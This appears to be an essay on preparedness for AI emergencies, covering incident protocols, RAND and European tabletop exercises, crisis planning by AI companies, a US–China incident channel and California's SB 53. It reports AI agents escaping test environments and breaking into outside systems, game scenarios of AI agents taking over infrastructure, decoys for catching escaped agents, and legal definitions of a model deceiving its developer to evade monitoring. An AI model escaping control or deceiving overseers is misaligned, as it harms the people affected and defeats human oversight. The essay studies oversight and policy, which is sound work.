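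This is a good reason to keep some operational details private. If a developer hides decoys in its systems to catch agents that have left their test environment, it should not publish the decoys' locations. But the Key Practices can recommend decoys in general terms without revealing any specific one. An agent that knows its developer has an incident plan still doesn't know which of its actions the developer can see. The agencies advise companies to assume, when building their defences, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes, so security that fails once an agent has read a public document is too weak.

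### What the protocol leaves open

The document is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking any law. The National Law Review expects the document's practices to become a benchmark for what counts as reasonable in lawsuits, contracts and insurance, which could give it some force. That can happen only because the document is public, since a court or an insurer can't easily hold a company to a standard the company could never read.

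It is also written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and may apply to those that deploy them. TechRadar complains that it neglects the organisations that get hacked. This is only partly fair, because one of the ten practices is to notify them, but it gives them little guidance on what to do once notified.

The protocol's most important gap for a sudden capability jump is that it is triggered by an agent's behaviour rather than its abilities. If a new model could do a year's worth of AI research in a month but did only what its developer asked, the developer would have no control incident or near-miss to report under the practices, and could cause a fast takeoff while following the whole document.

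Incidents can still be evidence of a jump. OpenAI described the Hugging Face break-in as a "warning shot" and expected many other models to reach similar capabilities soon. An official who received timely reports from every developer might notice that agents were suddenly escaping from environments that had contained the previous generation. But agents also escape because someone misconfigured a system, as in Anthropic's tests, so a rise in incidents alone would not show that capabilities had jumped.

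NIST also plans to revise its main guidance on incident response and set up a community to share lessons about AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's description of the agency's road map. The road map sets no deadlines for this work. Participants in the workshop behind the road map warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can react.

### Earlier proposals for an AI emergency

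Researchers had asked for something broader than the Key Practices. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The Key Practices deal with the first at an early stage. The definition of a control incident excludes the other two because they start with people deliberately misusing a model.

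RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. It found that governments and developers had no shared way of analysing the problem and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It recommended a common definition, escalation procedures that companies practise regularly, protection for whistleblowers and possibly mandatory reporting.

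The Key Practices provide a common definition and call for drills, but they still set no threshold for when a company's incident becomes a national emergency. A control incident can be far less serious than a loss of control in RAND's sense. OpenAI regained control of its agents after the Hugging Face break-in, though slowly. If the agents had instead copied themselves to computers OpenAI could not reach, the document would still direct OpenAI to inform the victims and the government, but it would not specify whether the incident had become a national emergency or who should take charge. Agencies could publish the threshold and name who takes charge without revealing how an agent might escape.

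China went further in ranking incidents. A national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, more than a year before the American document. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). They also divide the work into preparing, watching for early signs, responding and rebuilding, the same four phases China uses for natural disasters and epidemics. China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

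These rules also have a gap, because Chinese regulation still deals mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues propose adding frontier safety policies, their term for if-then commitments like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The capability tests in these policies would be part of the first two phases, before anything has gone wrong.

A similar addition would make the American protocol more useful for a sudden jump, since a test result could start the response even if every agent had behaved well. The proposal is weaker on what happens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compare their aim to fire-resistant building codes, and they largely leave to others the equivalent of fire escapes, which would limit the damage once something had gone wrong. A response triggered by test results would also work only if someone outside the company saw them. DeepSeek, one of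 China's leading developers, has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results.

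## Tabletop exercises and what was published from them

The Key Practices advise developers to hold drills for AI incidents, and governments can hold them too. The usual method is a tabletop exercise, in which participants discuss an invented crisis while playing the decision-makers. A good exercise exposes the weaknesses in a plan, and planners have more reason to keep these private than anything else in it. Organisers also tend to hold exercises in private because they think officials won't admit their agency is unprepared if a minister or a newspaper will hear about it. Several organisations have still published findings from AI exercises.

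### One game, step by step

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of games called "Day After AGI". RAND thinks the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to settle its policy in advance, and expects policy to develop mostly through crises. It runs the games to learn what officials in such a crisis would wish they had prepared. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one game, which RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025.

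Ten to sixteen people meet for two hours, with no preparation. They play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Each player represents the interests of an assigned post but need not imitate the person who holds it. The game is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics and technology are otherwise much as they are today.

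In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a huge cyberattack against self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, then discuss whom to suspect, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. At the end they have to recommend a course of action to the president.

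The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone. The players revise their advice and review what they recommended in the first turn. In some games they also consider what someone could have done to prevent the crisis.

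A notetaker records the discussion, especially the judgements the players' decisions depend on, the capabilities they wish they had, and the plans they wish someone had written (RAND calls these playbooks). The notes also cover needs that players only imply. For example, if a player asks which water plants she could safely disconnect, the government probably needs a list. RAND's analysts compare the notes from all the runs and publish an after-action report. They sort the material by problem, not by speaker, so they can publish most of its substance without saying who said what.

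### What the players were missing

The players' response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they saw a need to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so the players put a high value on identifying the attacker quickly. They also listed steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

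In all four runs, the players also doubted that the United States could switch off vulnerable machines on a large scale. They did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any shutdown would depend on the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to coordinate a shutdown. In two runs, players disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

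RAND used the same format for a biological crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They debated whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether restricting AI models is more useful than going after particular groups. Players can discuss all of this without learning how to make the virus, so the information hazard in planning for an AI-designed pathogen is smaller than it first appears.

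In October 2026, RAND published a broader report on loss of control, *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, based on 26 games held from June 2025 to February 2026. Two of the scenarios concern energy, one in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The other three are Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. In all five, advances in AGI outpace governance, and players have to produce both an immediate and a longer-term response. This premise is closer to a sudden capability jump than that of Robot Insurgency, where players deal with the damage but not the progress that made it possible. The findings are again key issues, missing capabilities and playbooks, this time for a period in which technical control, economic stability and public trust in institutions might all collapse.

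Two related reports show how such findings can become parts of a plan. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers another set of 26 games, some of which also used the Business and Civil Society scenario. It recommends emergency fiscal measures that legislators authorise in advance and that take effect once job losses pass a threshold. The plan's trigger, response and authority are then all settled before the crisis, and a government could publish them. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which is about authority, players faced a Chinese influence campaign that exploited Americans' anger about AI and ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They concluded that state and local officials might meet such a campaign first and have to respond without clear communication with federal agencies.

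### The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 players, all of them senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK's AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

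In the invented crisis, criminals were using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the developer would mean admitting a government failure and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an open model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no such leverage over a model anyone could download.

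This second turn is a useful test of the American framework, which reportedly excludes open models. If officials prepare only for closed models, their plan won't cover an open model that catches up. People can see this gap without knowing the NSA's test questions.

The officials struggled most to decide whether they faced a national crisis. They had no agreed threshold for one, so they spent time debating what was happening instead of responding to it. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. National agencies had never assessed how exposed important systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide what to protect first. International cooperation was necessary, but negotiations were too slow.

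The officials discussed whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more widely, potentially even with adversaries. The exercises produced a clearer answer on what to tell the public: specific, practical information for the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than broad warnings or silence. This supports the order of notification in the Key Practices, which starts with the owners of affected systems.

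### What a game can and cannot show

Exercises are good for finding gaps in authority and missing information. If fifteen experienced officials can't say who may order a data centre to disconnect, the gap probably exists outside the game too. Repeating a game with different people makes such a finding more reliable, because four groups are less likely than one to overlook an existing plan. Smith and colleagues argue that games are particularly suited to problems whose important factors are still unknown, because the players' discussion reveals which factors matter and how they relate.

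But the designers determine much of the result. Players of Robot Insurgency wanted to know who was behind the attack partly because the scenario hid it from them. A more informative finding is that the possible answers called for incompatible responses, though the designers influenced this too by supplying the courses of action that players discussed. Similarly, FlowGPT's state backing guaranteed that the officials would face a conflict of interest, which a government without a national AI champion might never have.

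A game also can't predict how a real crisis would go. Players know that nobody has died, and they have two hours to settle questions that would take their staffs days. They won't have to defend their advice to voters or live with its consequences. If three of four groups recommended cooperating with China, that wouldn't mean a real president had a 75 per cent chance of doing so. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view, and RAND wants many more runs before judging which policies are best. In some of those runs, players might be able to trace an attack quickly, which would show whether that ability changes their decisions.

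The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides a limited check on the game, and it supports the players' account of the problem more than their proposed solution. Robot Insurgency's players had said more than a year earlier that officials would struggle to tell whose AI agents were attacking. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and found out only when it compared stolen credentials with OpenAI. The players had wanted the government to be able to analyse AI systems and trace attacks, perhaps in partnership with AI companies, but in this case communication between two companies was enough.

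### CISA's exercise with AI companies

The US government held its first AI exercise with private companies on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia to work through a security incident involving an AI system. According to CISA, which organised the exercise, the participants included OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Palantir, along with the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. CyberScoop (2024) reported that cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada observed.

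CISA ran the exercise under TLP:AMBER, which restricted what participants could pass on, because one aim was to examine how each company would respond to an incident and where its plans needed improvement. A security chief who describes her company's slowest procedure is revealing information that attackers could use, and doing so in front of her competitors. She might also worry about the FBI or a customer's lawyers. Without some promise of confidentiality, she would have good reason to describe the official procedure and leave out what usually goes wrong.

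CISA later released the scenario as TLP:CLEAR, so other organisations can run the exercise themselves. It also used lessons from the exercise to write a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents, and tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025 as the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook explains what companies should voluntarily share about an incident or a weakness in an AI system, and how CISA will protect and use the information.

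The public playbook, which came out of a confidential discussion, gives CISA's advice on what companies should report but not the problems in the exercise that led to that advice. In September 2025, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the official web page for the exercises, had no after-action report and included only the first of the two scenarios. It still described the playbook as future work, eight months after CISA had published it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the playbook deals with the most serious problems that came up.

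The playbook has the same gap as the Key Practices, because it deals with security incidents. A sudden capability jump that involved no security incident would give a developer little reason to contact CISA.

### Whether officials speak frankly only in private

The argument for private discussion is plausible, and none of these exercises contradicts it, because none took place in public. They do contradict a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from it, that the findings must also stay private. The table shows what each organiser published and what it kept private.

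| Exercise | What the organisers published | What they withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, four runs | Summary of the scenario, players' agencies and seniority, detailed findings | Names and individual remarks |
| Viral Uplift, ten exercises | Scenario, types of player, findings | Who said what |
| RAND's loss-of-control games, 26 games | Names of the five scenarios, combined findings | Who said what |
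| Germany, the Netherlands and France | Scenario, countries, combined findings | Names, and which country's officials raised which problem |
| CISA, June 2024 | Participating companies and agencies, scenario, playbook | The discussion, including any company weaknesses |

RAND published the discussion but withheld the names, while CISA named the organisations but withheld the discussion. Either way, a reader can't tell which organisation has which weakness, information that could embarrass an official or help an attacker.

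RAND's findings are blunt enough to suggest that anonymity helps officials speak candidly. Players in Robot Insurgency said that the government was poor at shutting down vulnerable machines and that the United States had not done the thinking needed for a response plan. RAND had invited current officials from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. Most were civil servants, who would be unlikely to say this to a reporter under their own names.

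Most of the players were not officials, though, which weakens the evidence. RAND's figures for the four runs add up to 50 places, of which current or former government officials filled only 17 and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33. Analysts and former officials have less to lose than current officials by criticising the government. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. The fourth run consisted entirely of current and former officials, so only a finding that came up in every run certainly reflects what such a group said. The doubts about a large-scale shutdown did come up in every run.

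Nobody has tested the frankness argument directly by running the same game in private and in public and comparing what people admitted. Even in private, players may have held back in front of colleagues and a notetaker, and RAND's analysts then chose what to publish. The exercises show that useful findings can still be published, but not how much was left out.

Anonymity also has drawbacks. A reader told that "participants" considered a capability inadequate can't tell whether a former deputy secretary or a junior analyst said so, and can't ask the responsible agency whether it has fixed the problem. The European report combines the findings from three countries, so a French member of parliament can't tell whether the missing review of infrastructure is a problem in France. Publishing each country's findings separately would protect individuals just as well, though it might make governments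 less willing to take part. A reasonable compromise would be to give each government its own findings immediately and have it publish them once it has had time to act, perhaps after a year.

CISA would have found it harder to copy RAND's method. It had already named the companies, and only a few of them build frontier models, so a finding about frontier developers would have pointed to OpenAI and perhaps two or three others. If CISA had left the companies unnamed, the public would not have known which ones had helped to shape federal advice. Even with the companies named, CISA could have published the problems that several kinds of company shared and held back the rest until the companies concerned had fixed them.

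Some details of an exercise need to stay secret only until the organisers have finished using the scenario. Future players of Robot Insurgency, for example, should not know in advance that AI agents are responsible, because that would remove the uncertainty of the first turn. RAND nevertheless published this detail in October 2025, while planning to run the same scenario again.

Exercises with more prominent players can also be written up publicly. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published a report on an exercise about AI and biological risks held at the 2025 Munich Security Conference, with senior leaders from government, industry and research as players (NTI, 2025). AI companies have also reportedly run private exercises on a runaway AI (Tom's Hardware, *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*).

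### Whether governments publish their own exercises

No government appears to have published findings from its own exercise on a sudden capability jump, though some may have held such exercises in secret. The European exercises come closest, because a British government body helped develop them and serving officials took part. However, RAND published the findings, and the crisis involved criminals misusing a model. CISA, a government agency, ran its own exercise, but it concerned security incidents and led to a playbook instead of published findings.

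This leaves an important part of a plan untested in public. In Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and the European exercises, something has visibly gone wrong before the players meet. An exercise on a sudden jump could instead begin with a test result, such as a developer telling officials that its unreleased model did a year's worth of AI research in the past month. No one has been hurt, the company wants to continue, and two competitors may be a few weeks behind. The players would have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on, who can ask or order the company to stop, and who else to tell.

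A government could publish a good deal from such a game. It might report that officials could not agree on who had the authority to act, or that they needed test results that no company was obliged to give them. Legislators could fix either problem, but only if they heard about it. The government would have little reason to name the players or repeat company secrets, and it could leave out details of how officials would verify a developer's claims. Britain has released reports on its pandemic exercises, so a government can publish findings that reflect badly on its own preparations.

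## Plans for the politics after an AI disaster

After an AI disaster, legislators will have to decide how the law should change, and AI companies have begun preparing for this. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October 2026), Curi reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would happen if a catastrophe turned the public and politicians against them. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water.

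The planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the November midterms and then move fast to shut down AI. They also expected Democrats to face obstacles, because many members of Congress know little about AI, a slowdown in building data centres could hurt an already fragile economy, and people have downloaded many open models that no law can recall. The planning consists mainly of educating members of Congress, according to Curi. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now but want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after a disaster.

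OpenAI replied that its teams discuss a range of possible scenarios in "preparedness exercises", and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Curi does not name any of the planners, or any company apart from Anthropic and OpenAI. She quotes only an OpenAI spokesperson and a Democratic aide, both unnamed, and cites no documents, so readers can't tell whether a company has a written plan or a draft bill, or has only held a few meetings. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises, but not that they deal with public anger or legislation.

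Many industry insiders also told Axios that they expected a major event within six to 12 months. It is hard to treat this as a forecast without knowing how many people Axios asked or how many disagreed. Some security specialists are more sceptical. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet, which Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called "far-fetched" (Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*).

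### Private advice and public law

Some of this secrecy is ordinary. Tom's Hardware notes that companies in other industries also run exercises to check that they could keep operating after a disaster. A company's lawyers must be able to warn executives that the company might be liable, and they would hesitate to do so in writing if the victims' lawyers could read the warning. Staff may also speak more frankly in private, as organisers of tabletop exercises assume.

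These reasons apply to a company's advice about its own position. They are much weaker for its plans to influence emergency law, which would bind everyone and which Congress might pass very quickly. The CARES Act, the main American relief law of the COVID-19 pandemic, was signed slightly over a week after negotiations began, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. When Congress moves that fast, anyone who already has a finished text has a large advantage, and after an AI disaster that might be the company whose model caused the damage. Critics who first see the text that week would have little time to find the exemptions in it.

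Some politicians already distrust what AI companies say about regulation. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, wrote that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, as reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public.

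A company could keep its legal advice private and still publish the laws it would support after a disaster. For example, it could say which agency should be able to order it to switch off a model, and on what evidence. An attacker would learn nothing useful from this. The company would lose some bargaining power, because opponents could immediately demand the concessions it had said it would make after a catastrophe. That risk might discourage companies from considering such concessions at all, but it is a commercial reason for secrecy and has little to do with safety.

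### Agreements drafted before the crisis

Others have publicly planned for the same moment. The most detailed proposal is Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). The London think tank argues that rapid progress towards global rules for AI may become politically possible only in a crisis, when nobody will have time to negotiate from scratch. It therefore wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now and adopt them when the politics change.

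Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. They reached the final agreement faster because an American-led draft had been ready for years before enough governments supported it.

According to Chatham House, such a draft can work only if governments already agree on its scope, its main obligations and roughly how to handle countries that don't comply, and are ready to enforce it through existing bodies. It should also consist of separate modules, so that negotiators can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later. One module might set a "red line", a level of risk that the countries agree is unacceptable. If someone crossed it by using AI to design a biological weapon, for example, governments could be required to report the threat to one another. A similar module for a sudden capability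 jump could take effect when a government institute confirmed that a model could automate AI research.

Secrecy has a limited role in this planning. Informal talks helped in the Kigali case because countries could try out ideas without committing to an official position. But dozens of governments would have to read and discuss a draft treaty on AI, so its text would be hard to keep secret for long. Publishing it early would also give parliaments time to study the obligations before being asked to approve them in a hurry. A bigger weakness, which Chatham House concedes, is that governments may still lack the political will to use the draft when a crisis comes.

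Campaigners for stricter AI policy are preparing too. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, starts from the hypothesis that they would have more influence after a crisis if they prepared themselves and their policies beforehand. One advocate went further in a memo written for an event in early 2026 and later posted online with a few redactions. It describes a "February 2020" moment, when AI suddenly becomes the most important political issue, as COVID-19 did that year. The memo proposes that every organisation working on AI policy keep a checklist of specific tasks for the one to three crises it thinks most likely, and update it twice a year. Staff would then work backwards from the list to see what they should already have done, such as getting to know advisers to the relevant congressional committees.

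This is close to what the companies are reportedly doing, although the campaigners mostly want different laws. The memo's own history shows why both sides should let critics read their proposals early. In a crisis, politicians use the ideas that are ready, including bad ones that few people have examined. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the US government turned earlier reports on intelligence reform into law, but it also drew on old hostilities when it chose to fight Iraq.

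Publishing the checklist can't remove the risk that an organisation will declare an emergency too soon, which may make officials less willing to listen to anyone else who warns them about AI. The checklist's author suspects that fear of embarrassment will instead make people act too late.

### Contingency plans for governments

CNAS wants the US government to write "policy playbooks" that set out which legal powers officials could use against each emerging AI risk or capability, and who must be told as the danger grows. Unlike the federal incident protocol, a playbook could take effect after a test result alone.

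The argument for writing these plans early is that policy takes a long time to write, and AI can advance a lot in the meantime. Federal agencies typically need two to three years to make a regulation. Even the AI Action Plan, which Trump commissioned by executive order in January 2025, took 180 days, and in that time the length of software tasks that AI could complete nearly tripled.

CNAS accepts that playbooks could contain classified or legally privileged information where needed. It also recommends regular reports to Congress on AI and national security, with unclassified versions for the public, and officials could treat the playbooks the same way. Much of a playbook would describe laws that anyone can already read. CNAS itself published a list of the main ones:

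- **National Emergencies Act:** by declaring an emergency, the president can activate more than 130 other legal powers.
- **International Emergency Economic Powers Act:** the president can restrict international transactions, but only if the threat comes wholly or substantially from abroad.
- **Defense Production Act:** the president gets broad power over domestic industry, although its key provisions had expired when CNAS published its report in November 2025.
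- **Cybersecurity directives:** CISA can order civilian federal agencies to fix or disconnect vulnerable systems within hours or days, and it makes these orders public.

None of these powers was written for AI training runs. If an American company's model improved suddenly in an American data centre, the second law might not apply, because it requires a foreign threat, and CISA's directives wouldn't apply to the company's own systems. A reader can find these gaps without seeing a classified playbook, and Congress could fill them before an emergency.

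Public plans also help other countries. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, uses China's published emergency plan as a model. Australia's crisis framework names a lead minister and a plan for each kind of hazard it lists, but it doesn't list AI. The closest category is a cyber incident, which must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. A chatbot coaching someone through making a biological weapon wouldn't meet that definition, so officials might waste time working out who is in charge.

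The article recommends agreeing in advance on who can authorise measures such as restricting access to a model or asking data centres to act. It also recommends that officials meet AI companies and data centre operators before a crisis, since many of them have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. This advice is sound, though the first serious case, four months later, tested it only slightly. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal, but the existing cyber category probably covered what they did, and the worst problem was the delay in telling the government. The missing category would matter more in a sudden jump that involved no break-in.

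### Limits on emergency powers

A plan that gives officials new powers also needs rules for taking those powers away. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that fear of an AI catastrophe will make emergency powers seem normal before there is an emergency. Many American states let the governor declare an emergency after any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. The governor can often then suspend regulations, restrict people's movement and take over private property. Cato proposes that state legislatures limit these powers now.

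The proposed law would require an objective trigger for declaring an emergency, so neither public anxiety nor a company's internal warning would be enough by itself. For instance, an independent technical body might first have to find that an AI system had disrupted the power grid. The governor could then declare an emergency immediately, but the declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Even an approved emergency would end after a fixed time, and renewing it would require another vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available for AI incidents and exclude the most sweeping, such as taking over property.

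These limits have to be public to work. A court can't strike down a declaration for failing to meet a trigger the judges have never seen, and legislators can't refuse to renew an emergency if they don't know it is due to expire. Companies and citizens also need to know which orders they must obey and which they can challenge. A secret limit would bind a governor only if the governor's own staff were willing to enforce it.

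The evidence behind a declaration may need more protection. If an independent body found that a model could disable the grid, it could publish that finding and its reasons while showing the technical details only to judges and selected legislators. But Cato's trigger would work badly for a sudden capability jump, because the earliest evidence would probably be a company's own test results. Cato is right that those results should not be enough without outside scrutiny, but the technical body would then need access to the model before any disaster, and a state might have to require that access by law.

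Cato cites the pandemic as a reason to settle the limits early. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days in 2021, after the governor had already used the powers and the question had become needlessly partisan. Schwab (2026), however, argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that most of the limits states adopted after COVID-19 paralyse governors in a crisis without making them much more accountable. His objection applies less to the 14-day rule, which leaves the governor free to act in the first hours, than to a ban on particular powers, since nobody knows which powers an AI emergency will require.

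Chatham House would use a public trigger for nearly the opposite purpose. It wants governments to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when stated conditions are met, including powers to demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions. But it also wants judicial limits and strict transparency, to keep governments from using a crisis to avoid democratic accountability.

### The US–China incident channel

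Some crises would require two governments to talk within hours. On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also announced a separate US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

The Chinese State Council confirmed both a day later in nearly the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the name "super intelligence", but the State Council's English text kept "AI" throughout. The leaders also differed in tone. Before the summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi said that AI must always remain under human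 control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

Neither disagreement has to stop officials from using the channel, but missing details could. The White House did not say which agencies would run it or which incidents would qualify, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides were discussing out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The announcement also did not give a start date or make clear what information each side would share (InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026)).

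The best-known precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The public knew it existed, but leaders could use it privately. Chatham House recommends similar back-channels for AI crises, away from political pressure, because open talks among many countries are too slow for an emergency. It thinks open talks are still useful for agreeing on common terms and red lines beforehand.

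Suppose AI agents begin attacking Chinese hospitals from computers in the United States. Chinese officials may suspect the US government, as the players in RAND's games suspected China. An American official could use the channel to explain that the agents had escaped from a company's test, and to send technical details that would help the hospitals block them. If such messages were published at once, they might show other attackers how to get in, and the official might be less willing to admit an American mistake or offer a concession that opponents at home would call weakness.

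These reasons for secrecy apply to the messages and perhaps the names of the people who answer, but not to the rules for using the channel. AI companies need to know that the channel exists and which American agency runs it so that they can call the right people when their AI agents cross a border. The two governments could also publish the kinds of incident that qualify, the dates of connection tests and, after a delay, how often they have used the channel. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether the channel works or was only announced at a summit.

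Like the federal incident protocol, the channel might not cover a sudden capability jump in which nothing went wrong. If the jump happened at an American company, the US government would have good strategic reasons not to tell China. China might find out anyway and assume the worst. The two governments could decide in their public dialogue whether such a jump requires a message, even if they kept the message itself secret.

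## Laws that divide plans into public and confidential parts

In most of the cases so far, a company or an agency decided for itself what to publish. California and the European Union have taken part of that decision away from AI developers by requiring them to publish some of their safety plans, send some to a government office in confidence and keep the rest on file. Bank regulators treat large banks' plans for their own failure in much the same way.

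### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines by two conditions. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

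Each of these companies must publish a framework on its website. The framework describes how the company sets and tests its thresholds, what safeguards follow, how it protects unreleased model weights, how it responds to incidents and how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally. With each new frontier model it releases, the company must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

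The law makes a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, although only the state's attorney general can sue. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. The company can also rewrite its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop a promise, act on the change and tell the public almost a month later.

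A developer may redact the documents it publishes when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full text for five years but does not have to send it to anyone.

The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of any "critical safety incident" and, normally every three months, a summary of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. Both kinds of document are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must restrict the summaries to staff who specifically need them. The California Legislature justified the exemption by finding that releasing such documents might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is convincing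 while an incident is ongoing, but the exemption has no end date, so a report about a flaw that the company fixed years ago also stays secret. From 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymous, combined information about incidents.

Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event count:

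- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a thief copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would therefore have no incident to report under this law until someone was hurt. It is also unclear whether the law would have required a report of the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in injured nobody, so the answer depends on whether the agents' behaviour amounted to deceiving OpenAI and showed a higher catastrophic risk.

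### The European Union's Code of Practice

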